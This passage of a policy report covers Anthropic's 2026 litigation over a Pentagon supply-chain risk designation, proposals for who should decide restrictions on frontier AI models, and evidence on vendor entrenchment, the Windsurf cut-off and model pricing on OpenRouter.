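| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld by two judges to one |

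Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals ruling in detail. Under the 2018 law, a risk exists if "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive and accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, and that Anthropic would decide how those behaved.

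In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the technical claims more closely and found no dispute that Anthropic simply supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and the model does not change once it is in place. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The Pentagon was therefore much less exposed to a sudden loss of access than Fable's ordinary customers, whom Anthropic could cut off in an evening.

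These findings do not really contradict the appeals court, which was concerned with future versions of Claude. A military that plans operations around Claude can legitimately fear that the next model will refuse some of the work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

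The majority's reasoning is too broad. Every AI company shapes its next model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" system. Even an army that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would depend on somebody for the next version. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product.

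The government also did not behave as though it feared sabotage. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos.

The department could have dealt with most of the risk by buying from another supplier, which the California court agreed it was free to do. If it still wanted Claude, it could have asked for a contract that guaranteed each version for a fixed period and required notice before any change in what the model refuses. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over the delay of examining each contractor's uses one by one.

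The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law, so both decisions stand for now and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

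### Who should decide

| | Vendor | Officials, case by case | Regulator with published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mythos Preview in April | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June | None yet for American frontier models |
| Speed | Immediate | Hours to weeks | Slow, unless the law includes emergency powers |
| Knowledge | Knows the model best | Has secret intelligence; needs the vendor's help with testing | Depends on its staff and its access to models |
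| Conflict of interest | Sells the model | Buys models; was in court with one vendor | Large vendors may influence the rules |
| Way to object | Ask the vendor to reconsider | Negotiate or sue | Appeal under the rules |

The conflict of interest in the middle column is unusually serious. In June the administration was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its best model while fighting the company in two courts. Officials may have judged Fable entirely on its merits, but there was no published standard to check their decision against.

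Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* agrees that any government intervention should be predictable, but it is more sceptical of intervention and warns that large companies could capture the process until only a few models get through. This warning deserves weight because a company with hundreds of safety staff can satisfy a demanding rule more easily than a start-up can.

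*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, contains the most direct proposal for public control of access. It sorts AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously; open weights are suitable |
| Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems |
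| Frontier | The most capable systems and highest-risk uses | Vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights |

A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest applies. Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it quickly but without outside verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each system against published tests.

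The independent certifier is a better idea than the tiers. Under the tiers, only vetted organisations could use a model near the frontier, so the public would probably lose all access to Fable, even for cookery books and coursework. An assessor could instead assign each function of a model to a separate tier, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their filters. That would restrict dangerous biology without also restricting ordinary writing.

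The EU already has published rules, but its code of practice leaves companies to assess the risk themselves, as ALLAI noted. The code suggests forms of staged access that include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights at first. Under the AI Act, on which the code is based, the European Commission can separately require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

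An American rule could give officials an emergency power to suspend a particular function immediately, but require them to show their evidence to an independent panel within perhaps three days, with the vendor present and classified material handled in private. To withdraw an entire model, they would have to show that blocking the dangerous function was not enough. On the public evidence, the order against Fable would probably have failed that test by the following Monday.

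## Competition: partnerships, cut-off customers and prices

When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access to a model they could not run themselves. A vendor could exploit the same dependence to hold back competitors or keep customers from leaving. There is now a fair amount of market evidence on whether vendors have entrenched themselves this way. Most of it concerns closed models in general, because few researchers have studied the commercial effects of a particular safety restriction.

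### Four routes to entrenchment

Restricting a model could entrench its vendor, or a favoured partner, in four ways:

- A chosen partner can improve its products before its rivals get the model, as members of Project Glasswing could, and its staff get used to the vendor's tools.
- A customer may build its software around one API. Only the vendor and the cloud companies it licenses can sell a closed model, so a customer who dislikes the terms has to change models and cannot simply find another host.
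- The vendor may see what customers do with the model and copy the products that sell best.
- The vendor can cut off a customer that competes with it, or forbid customers to build competing models, as Anthropic's terms do.

All four depend on the lack of a good alternative. A company that can replace Claude with an equally good model in an afternoon has little to fear from them. Evidence about how easily customers can switch is therefore at least as important as the wording of contracts.

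### What the FTC found in the partnership contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships. By January 2025, the publicly reported investments came to about $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. FTC staff studied internal documents and answers that the companies supplied up to September 2024. The resulting report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes several terms that could make it harder to compete or to leave:

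- The cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to share in revenue.
- At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API. It could not attract customers to its API by offering them a newer or much better model there.
- The developers promised to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.
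- At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

Leaving a cloud company is also slow for technical reasons. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that developers can use only through their clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to switch to different ones if it left.

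The best evidence that providers can use data on customers' usage to compete comes from cloud companies that sell many developers' models alongside their own. These companies can see which models customers choose, so a start-up that sells through them gives a competitor useful market information. FTC staff found that at least one compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and used the results in business decisions.

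The study did not establish that any of this had harmed competition. FTC staff said that question was outside the study's scope, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They took evidence only from the five companies, not from rivals or customers who might have lost out. They also could not tell whether the developers' computing discounts were better than those other large customers negotiated privately.

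Ferguson voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He advised readers to skip that section or to read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not undermine the report's account of the contract terms, which staff took largely from the companies' own documents.

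The contracts are also better evidence of cloud companies' power over AI developers than of developers' power over their customers. API-only deployment did make Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's models much more valuable, because any cloud company could have offered the models if OpenAI had published their weights. But it doesn't explain the spending commitments, since a developer needs enormous amounts of computing whether or not it publishes its weights.

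### What competition authorities have said since

In June 2026 the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a brief that separates the market for models from the markets that supply it. The OECD reports that models have improved, prices have fallen and the technical lead has repeatedly passed from one developer to another. But it warns that established companies may become entrenched in the long run, especially in hardware and data.

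The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found many active AI start-ups, but also that large established companies frequently buy them. It also found that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is concentrated. This correlation could mean that innovation helps large companies grow or that large companies can afford more innovation.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been more worried about companies that control several layers of the AI business. According to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*, it feared that some had the ability and incentive to protect their power and extend it into new markets. By July 2026 its concern had moved to AI agents, which can choose and buy services for a user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* summarises the fear that a company controlling a model, a cloud or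 an operating system could favour its own agents over competitors'.

The CMA's evidence on switching was more reassuring, but it dates from 2023. Companies building services on models told the CMA that changing models was relatively easy, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The CMA was unsure that it would stay easy. An agent with access to a company's files, passwords and internal tools is probably harder to replace than the simple chatbots of 2023.

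National authorities have done some of this work in the European Union. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* describes a series of French opinions, including one from June 2024 on the market for the underlying models. Like the British and OECD papers, these opinions are market studies and do not decide a case against any vendor.

### Windsurf loses Claude

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a company that sold an AI tool for programmers. Windsurf's customers could choose among models from several vendors, and many chose Claude. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for three Claude models.

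Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly for commercial reasons. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

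Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, replied that the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the takeover, so Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. Windsurf had also not been given direct access to the Claude 4 models when they launched in May. The American Bazaar contrasts this with the treatment of other coding tools, such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot.

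To limit the damage, Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other providers, though not enough at first, and removed direct access to the three models for people on free plans and trials. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its product by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative.

The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, and Cognition, which makes Devin, announced an agreement to buy Windsurf instead. Two days later, on 16 July, Windsurf told paying users they had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests the link with OpenAI mattered more than the shortage of computing capacity, although Anthropic had been adding capacity in the meantime.

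Anthropic gave no safety reason, so the case is purely one of platform control. The company was understandably reluctant to supply a competitor, as most companies would be. But it also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it stood to gain if Windsurf's customers left.

It is much less clear whether the cut-off entrenched Anthropic. It lasted about six weeks, and Windsurf could offer Gemini and some Claude capacity throughout. The useful evidence would be how many customers left Windsurf and where they went. Even a comparison with Cursor, which kept its access, would be hard to interpret, because some customers may have left Windsurf over the takeover rumours.

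The episode may also have affected companies that never lost access. A start-up that depends on Claude now has a reason to avoid being bought by one of Anthropic's competitors, or at least to keep a second model ready. Keeping a second model ready would make the market more competitive.

### Cheaper models that few people chose

If customers could switch models freely, many would presumably choose cheaper ones that do the job equally well. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They compared each model's usage and price from May to September 2025 with its scores on standard tests.

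| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | About 80% | About 20% |
| Share of revenue | About 96% | About 4% |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Score on a test of graduate-level science | 100 (baseline) | About 90 |

Competition between hosts helps explain the low price. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are open, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five cloud services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Extra sellers therefore do little for customers if the vendor still sets the price.

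Some customers seemed to be paying more for lower-scoring models. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on the science test, against 67 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost less than a tenth as much, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more. Across the market, people used open-weight models 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and test scores.

Nagle and Yue then calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70 per cent if every customer of a closed model had moved to a cheaper open-weight one with a better score, wherever one existed. Applied to the whole market, the saving would have been roughly $25 billion in 2025.

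This figure is a rough guide at best. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market, and the calculation assumes that buyers elsewhere behave the same way. It also gives no value to any reason for choosing a closed model other than price and test scores. Nagle and Yue caution that low use of open models need not mean customers are making a mistake. Nagle works partly for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

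There are at least four possible reasons for it, and they have different implications for entrenchment:

| Reason | Why customers stay | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Their instructions, tests and tools suit one model | New customers choose open-weight models much more often than existing ones do |
| Quality | The closed model does better at work that standard tests miss | Blind trials on customers' own tasks favour the closed model |
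| Support | They want security guarantees and someone to hold liable | Open-weight models gain customers when a large company offers the same guarantees |
| Habit | Nobody has compared the alternatives recently | Customers move soon after someone shows them a comparison |

Only lock-in fits the definition of entrenchment well, and it is a weak explanation on OpenRouter, where a developer can change models by editing a single line. The developer would still have work to do after switching, such as rewriting instructions that suited the old model. But OpenRouter is a marketplace designed for switching, so its typical customer is unlikely to be a company that felt trapped by one vendor's API.

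The quality explanation has some support. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of closed models' most impressive improvements do not show up in public tests. Habit probably matters too. Nagle and Yue note that some customers could also have saved money by switching to newer, cheaper closed models, including small versions of Google's Gemini. Restrictions do not explain why customers who overlook better offers from closed vendors also stay away from open weights.

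### The market a year later

By July 2026 many OpenRouter customers had moved away from the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that these models' share of the marketplace's tokens fell from 62 per cent in January to 23 per cent six months later. The four companies' weekly token total still almost tripled, but the whole marketplace grew nearly eightfold. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

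This is strong evidence that API customers can leave, but token shares overstate how much the closed vendors lost. In 2025, closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open-weight models. If they still cost about eight times as much as all other models, their 23 per cent of the tokens would bring in about 70 per cent of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers use cheap open-weight models for large volumes of less valuable work and keep paying closed vendors for their most important tasks.

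Open weights also no longer guarantee a low price. Taboga gives the cost of running the same set of tests on several models in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

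Kimi K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used more tokens, so the tests cost only 29 per cent less. The cheapest model in the table was closed, so closed vendors are competing on price with each other as well as with open-weight models.

Customers also abandon particular models quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model version sold on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. The strongest versions typically lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of that lost share, or about two thirds under a different definition of the strongest versions.

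A vendor can survive this turnover if it keeps releasing good models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 per cent of the paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks. But the fall began when Anthropic released the model's successor, and in one week that September Anthropic still earned over 60 per cent of the revenue of the ten largest developers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ability a developer carries over to its next models loses roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, which is fast but much slower than a single version's decline.

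The lead has also changed hands between companies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead in July 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a leading index in October. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to about five. That is a real improvement, but a market above 1,800 still counts as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines.

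Prices have fallen by a factor of about 600 since 2020, according to Du's figures, but the prices of flagship models have not followed this trend. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70 per cent a year because new models offer more for the money. Vendors rarely cut the price of an existing model. A customer who cannot get the newest models therefore misses most of the benefit of competition, so Windsurf's lack of Claude 4 was more serious than its shortage of older versions.

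Nearly all this evidence comes from one marketplace, whose customers are unusually willing to switch and often use several vendors at once. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts do not appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch more slowly, because they have to test a new model with their existing systems. If API-only deployment does lock customers in, it probably does so mostly among these large companies.

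### Separating restriction from money, talent and scale

Closed vendors would have large advantages even if they restricted nothing. Training one of the strongest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few people know how to do it. Some developers waited months to rent AI chips in 2023, according to the FTC study. Publishing weights does not solve the shortage of computing capacity. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's capacity and it had to pause new subscriptions.

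Investors seem to think these other advantages matter. In the three days around Kimi K3's launch, shares in Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, fell by 35 per cent and shares in MiniMax by 17 per cent. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5 and 2 per cent respectively. Taboga suggests that large customer bases, finished products and a reputation for reliability gave the American companies more protection. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, Chinese companies that also publish weights but have big businesses in other areas, barely fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because other news moved share prices on the same days and the contracts are thinly traded.

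To isolate the effect of a restriction, researchers need cases in which only the restriction changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close, because Moonshot was the only seller for 12 days before other companies could host it, while the model, training costs and staff stayed the same. Researchers could compare the price and Moonshot's share of the model's traffic before and after the change, using a closed model of the same age to allow for the normal decline after a launch. A sharp fall in either would show how much exclusive hosting had been worth. The comparison might understate the effect, since customers knew from the start that the weights were coming and Moonshot may have set its price accordingly.

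The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 offers a way to test how much customers depend on Anthropic, because Anthropic did not choose it and it had nothing to do with price or quality. OpenRouter's records could show whether Fable's users moved to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors, and how many came back in July. But they would reveal little about long-standing customers, because Fable had been out for only three days when it was shut down.

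Early access would be the easiest to test, if a vendor agreed. Suppose 200 organisations qualify for a programme like Glasswing but the vendor can admit only 100 at first. It could choose the first 100 at random and admit the rest six months later. If the first group then spent 40 per cent of its AI budget with the vendor and the second group spent 30 per cent, the ten-point difference would be a good estimate of how much early access increased the vendor's share of their spending. The vendor's size, talent and computing could not explain the difference, because both groups deal with the same company. The same experiment could also measure the safety benefit, by comparing how many flaws each group repaired during those six months.
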